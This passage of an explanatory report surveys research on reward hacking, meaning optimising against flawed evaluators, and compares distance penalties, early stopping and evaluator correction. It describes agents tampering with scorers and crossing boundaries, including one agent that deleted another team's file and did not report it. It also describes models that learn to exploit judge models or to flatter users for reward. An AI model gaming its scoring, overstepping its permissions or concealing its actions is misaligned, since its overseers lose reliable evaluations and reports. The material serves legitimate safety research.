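The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M but are less decisive about the exact formula, because plain log M fits the smallest proxy almost as well. The tests covered only selection and reweighting of existing answers, with no policy training or human labels. The study lowers the expected return on data. A developer who wants to optimise much harder against a reward model should expect to need many times more comparisons, and even then to gain only a little.

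### Four shapes of the true-performance curve

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four possible results, one of which is a rise followed by a fall. The one-number model can produce three of the four by changing only the starting point, while the evaluator's target stays at 5 and the true optimum at 0.

| Start | True loss at start | True loss at the end | Shape of true performance |
|---|---|---|---|
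| 7 | 24.5 | 12.5 | Steady gain |
| −10 | 50 | 12.5 | Gain, then loss |
| 2 | 2 | 12.5 | Immediate loss |

A bad starting strategy can therefore improve under an evaluator that would ruin a good one.

The remaining shape, loss followed by gain, requires the system to pass through worse outputs before it reaches better ones. Suppose a model admits that it doesn't know the answer half the time (worth 0.5), gives a confident wrong answer 49 percent of the time (worth 0.2), and gives a correct answer 1 percent of the time (worth 1). The scorer ranks correct answers highest but ranks confident mistakes above honest admissions. A single answer is worth 0.36 on average. The scorer's top pick from five answers is worth 0.25 on average, because it is usually a confident mistake. Its top pick from 100 is worth 0.71, because a batch that large usually contains a correct answer.

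Khalaf and colleagues explain the shapes by sorting all outputs by score and looking at the two ends of the ranking:

- Steady gain: true quality rises with the score at both ends.
- Gain, then loss: quality rises with the score at the bottom and falls at the top.
- Immediate loss: quality falls at both ends.
- Loss, then gain: quality falls at the bottom and rises at the top.

The condition on the highest-scoring outputs is the more reliable one. Under enough selection pressure, only these outputs are chosen, so the trend among them determines whether the true reward ends up rising or falling. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues used a proxy that matched the true reward except among the highest-scoring outputs, where they reversed the relationship. The true reward still rose and then collapsed as n increased.

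The start of the curve depends on everything the system currently produces, not just on its worst outputs. In Gans's example with α = 0.62, the outputs from lowest to highest reward are B, C and A, with true acceptability of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. Acceptance rises throughout, even though C is less acceptable than B, because C is too rare to lower it.

The curve can turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues also state that it turns at most once for any bounded true reward. Suppose true quality is 0 in the bottom half of the ranking, 1 from there to the 90th percentile, 0 up to the 99.9th, and 1 above that. Average quality under best-of-n is then 0.40 for a single answer, 0.61 for n = 3, 0.05 for n = 45 and 0.63 for n = 1,000. The curve does turn at most once if true quality changes direction only once along the ranking. A developer rarely knows that in advance, so one observed peak doesn't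 rule out a higher one.

Choosing n well still matters. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n is statistically optimal if the goal is to win comparisons and n is well tuned, but best-of-n remains vulnerable to reward hacking. If a proxy disagrees with the true reward throughout, Khalaf and colleagues find that it is best not to optimise against the proxy at all.

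### How often current models exploit their scoring

The curves describe what happens when someone optimises against a flawed score, not how often finished models exploit flaws in their tasks. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios.

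According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it didn't report the deletion.

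The cheating rates range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, so the rate can differ almost eightfold between models from the same developer.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a narrower range of attempted cheating rates in cybersecurity tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models. The rates ran from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its rates as lower bounds, because the language model that searched the records for cheating may have missed some. The two studies used different tasks and models, so their rates are not directly comparable.

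Neither set of rates shows how much the cheating reduced true performance, or whether a flawed training score caused the cheating. A low rate is also limited reassurance if developers later optimise the model against a score that rewards the same shortcut. In Gans's example, output C starts at 2 percent, and strong enough optimisation makes it the only output left.

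## The case for limiting how far a system may move

In Gans's example, the worst output takes over only if the optimisation is strong. A distance limit keeps the optimisation weak by holding the system near its starting point. The main argument for such a limit is that designers rarely know an evaluator's errors in advance. If they did, they would correct them. A distance limit does not require designers to list the errors, and it offers some protection even against errors nobody has thought of.

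A score should also be most reliable near the starting point. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a metric because it tracks their goal in the behaviour they have in mind. In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars regulate the traffic around human drivers. The goal is short journeys and the metric is average speed, which works well as long as all the cars drive roughly as people do. Cars trained on average speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a sample of human driving would not have revealed the problem.

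A designer who saw this could add a rule about ramps. But there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*.

### The KL penalty

The usual distance limit for language models is a KL penalty. As in Gans's example, training maximises the average reward minus a weight, β, times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The divergence is the average, over outputs that the new policy produces, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its starting probability. β sets how much reward the system must gain to justify a given movement.

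Under the best policy, every output has the same value of reward − β log(new probability / starting probability). If these values differed, shifting a little probability from an output with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the total. This gives the solution in Gans's example, which multiplies each starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

The penalty therefore protects most against exploits that are rare at the start. Suppose an exploit has a starting probability of one in a million. To become as likely as an answer that the starting policy gives almost every time, it needs a reward advantage of β × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. If an exploit's starting probability is exactly zero, no reward can introduce it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that language models rarely assign a probability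 of exactly zero to anything. However, the probability of a particular long text can be extremely small.

### An anchor in the one-number model

To anchor the one-number model to its start at −10, add a penalty of β(x + 10)²/2 to the evaluator's loss. The system then comes to rest at

x = (5 − 10β) / (1 + β)

| Weight β | Resting point | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 12.50 |
| 0.1 | 3.64 | 6.61 |
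| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −2.50 | 3.13 |
| 2 | −5.00 | 12.50 |
| 5 | −7.50 | 28.13 |

A penalty weight of 0.5 brings the system exactly to the true optimum, even though the evaluator is as wrong as before. Any weight between 0 and 2 is better than no penalty. At 2, the system stops as far below the optimum as it would have ended above it without a penalty, and heavier penalties are worse than none.

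Stopping early has the same effect here. An unpenalised system that stops after t steps ends up exactly where a penalty of weight β would have left it if β/(1 + β) = 0.9ᵗ. A weight of 0.5 corresponds to stopping between steps 10 and 11. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found much the same equivalence in their language models.

The best weight depends on the evaluator's error. If the evaluator's target is a positive number c, the best weight is c/10, but a designer who knew c could correct the target instead. The table below shows the results when the designer doesn't know c and chooses a weight of 0.5.

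| Evaluator's target | True loss without penalty | True loss with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 12.5 | 22.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 15 | 112.5 | 22.2 |

The penalty makes the result worse when the evaluator is correct or its target is too close to the start, but it prevents the largest losses when the target is far beyond the optimum. Over these five targets, it reduces the worst loss from 112.5 to 22.2.

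For reward models, Aouad and colleagues would base the KL budget on the number of comparisons, but this addresses only errors from too little data, not a bias that all the graders share.

### Early stopping and the angle between two rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that requires less knowledge of the error. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, or situation the system can be in. The frequencies for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, like a cut gem in many dimensions. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of its frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction, and policies further in that direction earn more.

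Suppose the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's. A system that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction improves on both until it reaches a face and has to continue along it. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, which can happen, the true reward falls while the proxy still rises. Every further turn reduces the proxy's gain per unit of distance and makes a fall in true reward more likely.

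The designer must supply an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the system moves within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction, it moves within 90° of every reward the bound allows, so none of them can fall. The system can therefore continue as long as the proxy's gain per unit of distance is at least sin θ times its maximum, which is the gain from moving in the proxy's own direction. That threshold is 17 percent of the maximum for a bound of 10° and 87 percent for a bound of 60°.

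To limit updates, the designer needs to know how large the evaluator's error could be, but not its direction. This is an advantage over correcting the evaluator, which requires knowing both.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. When the angle was known, the rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops as soon as any reward within the bound could fall, and in most of the experiments the true reward would not have fallen. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. If the designer's bound is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as without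 early stopping.

### When a poor metric still helps

Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitably limited system can benefit from a metric that would be disastrous without the limit. Their agent knows exactly how the world responds to each policy and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They measure the proxy's quality by how many bits of information it contains about the true reward. The baseline is the best policy anyone could choose without knowing anything about the world or the reward. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies still, which accomplishes nothing but does no harm.

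Without a limit, the agent does far worse than this baseline unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information. The amount required is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must list before at least one is likely to be attainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

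The proof assumes that the true reward of one outcome can't be used to predict the reward of another, except at most within the same known group. Real preferences are more regular, since people who dislike one kind of blackout usually dislike the others too. The result is therefore more useful as a warning about strong optimisation than as an estimate of how much information a real metric needs.

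A KL penalty reverses this conclusion. However little information the designer can provide, some proxy within that limit beats the baseline when combined with a suitable penalty weight. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies do not always turn out equally good.

The covariance rule from Khalaf and colleagues explains why. A score that contains even a little information about the true reward can have a positive covariance with quality among current behaviours, so slight pressure to raise the score improves quality. Strong pressure selects only the behaviours with the highest scores, and a little information is not enough to make those scores reliable.

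But the theorem doesn't specify which weight a designer should choose, and the guaranteed improvement may be tiny. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that limiting a system reduces the value it can produce.

### Rare outputs with enormous scores

A small KL divergence doesn't always mean a small change in the score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail if the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then behave normally almost all the time, occasionally produce an output with an enormous score, and raise its average score by any amount while barely increasing the divergence.

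For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The table shows two ways of raising the average score by 15.

| Size of error sought | Starting probability | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| Over 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same two divergences could raise the average score by at most 0.55 and 0.02 respectively. In the second row, 99,999 outputs in 100,000 are as good or bad as before, so true performance stays close to its starting level. Despite the paper's title, the theorem predicts wasted optimisation here.

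This objection has good replies. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that mostly looked normally distributed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. The best text they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13, and would have raised average reward by less than 0.03. Their search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out worse exploits.

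Designers can also cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. This works if extreme scores are always mistakes. But capping a trading program's rewards would remove its incentive to avoid huge losses, which would introduce a new systematic error.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises true performance without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. Since Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true performance fall, Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence fails in practice. Without independence, the result can fail even if errors average zero at every level of quality. If the evaluator makes large errors only on mediocre answers, the highest scores will go to mediocre answers that it overrates.

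### Measuring distance by the states a system reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues keep the distance limit but measure distance differently. A KL penalty normally compares two policies' action probabilities. In their simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each decision stays close to the starting policy by that measure, yet the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there.

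They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio minus 1. An outcome that has become 1,000 times as likely therefore contributes 999 instead of 6.9. In the heavy-tail example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 for the policy with the more common exploit and 100 million for the other, so the rarer exploit now has the larger divergence. More generally, the average score can rise by at most the score's starting standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. If that standard deviation is finite, a tiny divergence can no longer allow a huge rise in the average score.

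Their main theorem uses the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward, measured on the starting policy's behaviour. If each reward is in units of its own standard deviation under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence))

This holds for any new policy that does only things the starting policy sometimes does. It also implies a penalty on the square root of the divergence, weighted by the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²).

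In Gans's example, r is 0.88. With the weight this implies, the best policy produces A 95 percent of the time, C 5 percent and B never. The theorem guarantees an acceptance rate of at least 83 percent, and the actual rate is 87 percent. A KL penalty reaches at most 86 percent, and only if someone finds the right weight.

This is the best available way to choose a weight. Before any optimisation, a designer can estimate r by carefully grading a sample of the starting policy's behaviour. But the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement, because if r is low, its lower bound on the gain may be negative for every policy except the starting one.

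Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments. The table gives the true reward (higher is better). For the chatbot, a larger reward model supplied the true reward, and comparing states is equivalent to comparing actions.

| Environment | Starting policy | No limit | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
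| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five environments, optimising without a limit was worse than not optimising at all. The chi-squared penalty improved on the starting policy in every one, while the ordinary KL penalty brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and glucose simulations. In traffic and glucose control, the chi-squared penalty closed about 85 percent of the gap between the starting policy and one trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, it closed only 11 percent. The proxy there omitted the political consequences of some decisions, and staying near the starting policy could not correct that omission.

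The results somewhat overstate how well every kind of limit would work in practice, because each figure is for the weight that worked best. Finding that weight requires measurements of the true reward, which a designer may not have. The chi-squared penalty performed well over a wider range of weights, but it is harder to implement because no formula gives the divergence over states directly. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimate the divergence from its output.

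*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses the same correlation and trains against the worst true reward compatible with it. Its penalty resembles the one from Laidlaw and colleagues but is smaller for movement that the proxy rewards. In five environments, it gave better worst-case results. Both methods still need a value for r, so anyone using them must know roughly how good the evaluator is.

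### KL penalties in language-model training

Experiments on language models have been less encouraging for the standard KL penalty. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained to score well with a judge model and learned to exploit it. The experimenters tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, as well as no penalty. According to a stronger judge model, the trained models exploited the training judge to a similar degree at every weight.

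*ARMOR* (2026) examines models at the point in training where overoptimisation begins. KL penalties made training more stable but reduced improvement. Part of the problem is that KL divergence mainly penalises outputs that were unlikely at the start, and hardly penalises the loss of good ones. A policy can abandon half of its original behaviour, keep the rest in the same proportions, and still have a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats from the original.

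In those experiments, the penalty tied the model to the best version so far, because tying it to the original model made performance deteriorate rapidly. But an anchor that moves doesn't limit total distance, so it works more like a cap on each update. In the one-number model with a weight of 0.5, the system first settles at 0. If the designer moves the anchor to each new resting point, the system next settles at 3.33, then at 4.44, and eventually approaches 5. Moving the anchor is safe only if the best version is chosen without relying on the faulty evaluator.

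Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards because it slows learning. They propose steering training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in the policy changes its score a lot, because exploits often lie on such peaks. This worked better than a KL penalty in their experiments and doesn't tie the model to its starting point. But it doesn't protect against a wrong optimum that is broad and smooth. In the one-number model, the evaluator has exactly the same shape as the true loss, so avoiding sharp peaks would still leave the system at 5.

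### Starting policies that only imitate

A distance limit is only as safe as the behaviour it allows near the starting point. For a language model, the starting point is usually a model trained to predict what people write. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that such a model is a poor substitute for the people themselves. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor can't determine for certain what people would do, so it assigns some probability to actions they would never take.

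An optimiser can exploit that uncertainty. If the predictor gives such an action a probability of one in a million, the system can take it with certainty at a KL divergence of 13.8. Cohen and colleagues prove that, after a simple unprecedented event, a policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward while staying close to an ideal predictor. How close it stays depends on the length of the shortest programs that describe the event and the goal, and only indirectly on the amount of training data. More data makes simple new events rarer, but so slowly that the divergence a designer can safely allow barely increases.

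The theorem concerns an idealised predictor that no computer can run. When Cohen and colleagues trained a real language model with a KL penalty, the model did exploit the predictor's tendency to give simple behaviour some probability, with bad but not catastrophic results. They don't conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure. Total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, would be worse even with a perfect model of trusted people. If a system took a disastrous action 1 percent of the time and those people would never take it, total variation distance would count this as a small change, whereas the KL divergence would be infinite.

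Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the starting policy with one that asks a person for help when it is uncertain what people would do. In theory, the limit then excludes actions that people might not take, instead of allowing any action that they might. The method requires too much computation to carry out exactly, and they could not test it.

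## The case for correcting the evaluator

In the one-number model, a limit on updates leaves the evaluator's target at 5, so the system still moves toward 5 and the designer has to stop it in the right place. Correcting the evaluator moves the target, and halving the error cuts the final true loss from 12.5 to about 3.1 without anyone having to choose a stopping point. The system can also still make the useful move from −10 toward 0, which a heavy penalty would block.

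The correction doesn't have to be exact. Any new target between −5 and 5 gives a lower final loss than before, so a designer who knows the target is too high can lower it by any amount less than 10, twice the actual error, and still reduce the loss. But the designer must get the direction right. Raising the target to 7.5 by mistake would increase the final loss to 28.1.

As with a fully correct evaluator, the benefit takes time to appear. The target at 2.5 gives a lower true loss than the target at 5 only from step 13 onward.

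### Goals that compete for resources

The best-known theoretical argument for correction is in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In its model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The designer can include only some of the attributes in the proxy, and the system keeps raising the proxy in any way the resources allow.

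The paper's example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the proxy contains only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each.

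| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 7.00 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.00 | 6.40 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.50 | 2.78 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system helps by moving resources from attributes that have plenty to attributes that have little. After the midpoint, it does the opposite. The damage ends at 14.1 only because the constraint uses squares, so pushing diversity below 0 would consume resources instead of freeing them.

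In other cases there is no such stopping point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that continued optimisation eventually pushes true utility arbitrarily low under two conditions. One is that, for every level of utility, the possible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This typically holds because of diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it takes, until it adds almost nothing. If every unit of every attribute always added the same utility and took the same resources, the system could trade one attribute for another forever without doing harm.

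The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the system converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the system could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute further. The harm then depends on how bad those minimums are.

Under these conditions, if the proxy omits anything, the eventual outcome is the same whichever attributes it includes and however it is optimised. This is also a problem for evaluator correction, because adding a third metric to the website's proxy improves the proxy but doesn't stop it from failing in the long run.

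### Freezing what the proxy omits, or revising the proxy

The first of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. This is a targeted limit on impact, and it assumes that the system can identify and preserve a long and partly unknown list of attributes. It can also block useful changes. In the website example, diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units of resources, so holding them constant leaves revenue and engagement at 1 each and true utility at 16, although 20 is possible.

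Alternatively, people could revise the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing by itself, because the system might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. In that worst case, the best policy is to switch the system off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning it never sacrifices more of an omitted attribute than the gain in the proxy requires.

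At each revision, the designer builds the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, which on the website are the scarcest ones. The designer would start with revenue and engagement, as before, but would stop or change the proxy as all four attributes approached 5.

Correcting the evaluator works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for the designers to revise the proxy before it becomes misleading, and doesn't resist the revisions. The most demanding assumption is that the designers always know which attributes matter most at the margin. That includes well-being, which they left out because they could hardly measure it.

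The guarantee also fails if too many attributes tie for the highest marginal value. Suppose three attributes are at 1, the fourth is at 9.85, and the proxy can include only two. The system might then take resources from the third scarce attribute instead of the abundant one. Combining the remedies solves this. The designer puts the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value in the proxy, and the system holds everything else constant. The system can then only move resources from the abundant attribute to the scarce one, and repeating the procedure leads to the true optimum. The combination needs the assumptions of both remedies.

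The required slowness is a limit on updates, but its purpose in this theory is to give people time to correct the proxy. Without that correction, it would only delay the harm.

### How many labels a correction takes

Correcting a reward model usually means collecting more human judgments. Aouad and colleagues found that more comparisons of the same kind bring quickly diminishing returns, so it matters which new ones are collected. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) calculates how many comparisons a designer needs when the feedback is biased on some inputs.

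In the calculation, two rival theories of what people want disagree about a fraction α of the inputs. On those inputs, graders pick a given action with probability 1/2 + ε if one theory is true and 1/2 − ε if the other is. Everywhere else, their labels are coin flips. Let γ be the loss from acting on the wrong theory. After n labels on random inputs, the expected loss in the worse of the two cases is at least

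(γ/4) × e^(−nακ)

where κ is about 8ε² for small ε. This lower limit shrinks exponentially as labels accumulate, so the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/(αε²). Halving ε quadruples it.

Suppose the theories disagree about 1 percent of inputs and the labels there split 60 to 40. To reduce the expected loss to 1 percent of γ, any method needs at least about 4,000 labels on random inputs. If someone can flag the affected inputs, the minimum falls by a factor of roughly 1/α, to about 40 labels, and a simple majority vote reaches the goal with about 230. Flagging doesn't reduce the number of inputs needed, because finding 230 affected inputs still means looking through about 23,000.

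A designer who doesn't know which inputs are affected would need many more labels than the minimum. A majority vote over all the labels would take about 2.3 million, because the coin flips add so much noise.

An imperfect flag still helps, but if it catches only half of the affected inputs, the designer has to search twice as many inputs. If half of the flagged inputs are false alarms, the majority vote needs about 920 labels instead of 230. Gaikwad suggests building a flag by looking for inputs on which two separately trained reward models disagree, or on which a reward model contradicts a carefully checked sample. Disagreement between models would not reveal a bias that both have learned.

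The calculation has a serious gap because it assumes that the labels on affected inputs depend on which theory is true. People might want short answers and graders usually recognise this, or people might want long answers and graders usually get it wrong. The labels would be the same in both cases, so no number of them can show which is true, with or without a flag. Gaikwad's definition of the bias, taken literally, describes this situation, although the proofs assume that the labels would differ. The designer would then need a different kind of evidence, such as verdicts from better-informed graders. Gaikwad proposes experiments but reports no results.

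### Testing new evaluators on trusted cases

Another approach is to improve the evaluator automatically, accepting each new version only if it does better on cases with known answers. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the kind of search among self-modifying coding agents used in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

In each stage of the search, one frozen evaluator scores all the agents that depend on it, while the search produces rival evaluators. At the end of the stage, the program compares the evaluators on a fixed set of trusted cases, such as papers with known accept or reject decisions. If a rival does best, it becomes the evaluator for the next stage, and the program deletes the old evaluator's scores.

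The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, so a lucky streak on a few cases is not enough for a rival to replace the existing evaluator. For example, if a rival gets 9 of 10 verdicts right, there is a 95 percent chance that its true accuracy is above 0.64. For an existing evaluator with 80 of 100 right, that threshold is 0.73, so the existing evaluator stays.

Iacob and colleagues prove a limit on how far the evaluator can drift at each replacement. If every estimate of an evaluator's accuracy on the full trusted set is off by at most η, the new evaluator can be at most 2η less accurate on that set than the old one. The worst case occurs when the program underrates the old evaluator by η and overrates the new one by η. If the standard for judging evaluators also changes by at most δ between stages, the limit is 2η + δ.

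With η at 0.01 and a fixed standard, these losses could in principle add up to 20 percentage points of accuracy over ten replacements. If the program measures accuracy exactly, each replacement must improve it, so evaluators cannot drift on the trusted cases. But this guarantee covers only those cases. If they share a systematic error, the search will favour evaluators that reproduce it. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the trusted set is weak or biased.

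They tested the method on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. Their best coding agent solved 82.1 percent of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 percent for an agent from a similar search with a fixed evaluation. More accurate scoring probably explains little of this gain, because the winning agent appeared after three replacements and every code reviewer before the final one approved more than 80 percent of the faulty patches it judged. The agents and reviewers share a codebase, so changes for one may have helped the other.

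The final reviewer was much better at catching faults. On patches that both it and earlier reviewers judged, it approved 19 percent of the faulty ones, while the earlier reviewers approved 85 percent. But it also approved fewer of the correct patches, 47 percent compared with 89 percent.

The experiment on paper reviewing comes closer to correcting a known systematic error. A reviewer from the older kind of search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers accepted by a reviewer that had since been replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30 percent of both kinds of paper and matched the trusted decisions 80 percent of the time.

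Those trusted decisions accepted half of the human-written papers, so the new reviewer is too strict with human authors, which is part of why it treats human-written and AI-written papers equally. No expert checked whether the AI-written papers deserved rejection. The correction may therefore have replaced some of the old bias with a new one in the opposite direction.

### Training with a description of the evaluator

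Designers sometimes know what is wrong with their feedback but can't get better feedback. For such cases, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a description of the evaluator to every training example. When people later use the model, its instructions describe a better evaluator than any used in training. In the one-number model, this would be like training the system on targets of 3, 5 and 7, each labelled with its error, and then asking for the behaviour that goes with an error of 0.

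In one experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a language model on political writing from four partisan viewpoints and labelled each text with its viewpoint. They then used the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. The model was even-handed in 64.8 percent of tests, compared with 49.8 percent after the same training without labels. Randomly shuffled labels did not help, so the extra text alone can't explain the improvement. The model had scored 82.0 percent before any of this training, so the labels undid slightly less than half of the damage from the biased texts. However, the trained model refused fewer requests than the original.

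The other experiment rewarded a model for flattery. The model had to judge whether a user's answer to a simple sum was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how easily the imagined evaluator could be swayed. Without a label, the two choices earned about the same reward on average, so the model had little reason to correct the user. When the model was trained with labels and then given the strictest one, the average share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 47.9 to 21.6 percent. Results varied widely, and the method failed in three of the nine training runs.

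Both experiments are small and use artificial biases that the experimenters could describe perfectly. Like the flag in Gaikwad's calculation, the method requires someone to know how the feedback is wrong, so it does not protect against errors nobody has noticed.

### Optimising against a corrected evaluator

The main objection to evaluator correction is that some error always remains and the system will optimise against that too. With the target at 2.5, the one-number system still passes the true optimum between steps 15 and 16, then gets worse while its score improves. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who write contracts: both have to translate their goals into terms that someone can implement, and the translation loses something. Corrections can also fail outright, as happened with some attempts to fix a language-model judge by rewriting its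 rubric. Iacob and colleagues cite research in which models learned a general skill of exploiting gaps in an evaluator and adapted it when the evaluator changed.

A single correction is therefore unlikely to be enough, but repeated corrections can keep reducing the harm. In the one-number model, if each correction halves the remaining error, the final loss falls from 12.5 to 3.1, then 0.8, then 0.2. Developers can repeatedly correct a reward model by collecting new judgments on the latest policy's outputs. The result depends on whether the corrections keep up with the system's ability to exploit the remaining errors.

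Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model this as a race between a benchmark's owner and a developer who wants high scores. The benchmark covers only some of the tasks that matter to society. In each round, the owner reveals k test tasks, and the developer gradually learns what the benchmark favours. If the benchmark always draws on the same mix of tasks, the upper limit on the harm after t rounds is proportional to

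kt / (kt + N)

where N is the number of tasks that matter. This approaches 1 as the rounds continue. Now suppose the owner also shifts a fraction ρ of the benchmark's weight toward neglected tasks in each round. What the developer has learned goes out of date, and the corresponding term levels off at k/(k + ρN). With 400 tasks and 8 revealed per round, that is 0.17 if ρ is 10 percent and 0.09 if ρ is 20 percent.

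Truong and colleagues also ran a simulation based on AI models' results on MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The harm kept growing with a fixed mix of tasks, but with corrections it peaked and then declined. It ended lower when the corrections were faster.

The simulation favours correction because it finds gaps by comparing the benchmark with the tasks that matter. A real owner has to rely on audits and user reports, which may miss the same things the benchmark misses. Real corrections can also be very slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a public suite of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

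*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives an economic reason why corrections may fall behind. AI systems can cheaply carry out and optimise some tasks whose results are too expensive for people to check. For those tasks, the designer may never get the evidence needed to correct the evaluator again.

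## The case for outside checks that the score cannot overrule

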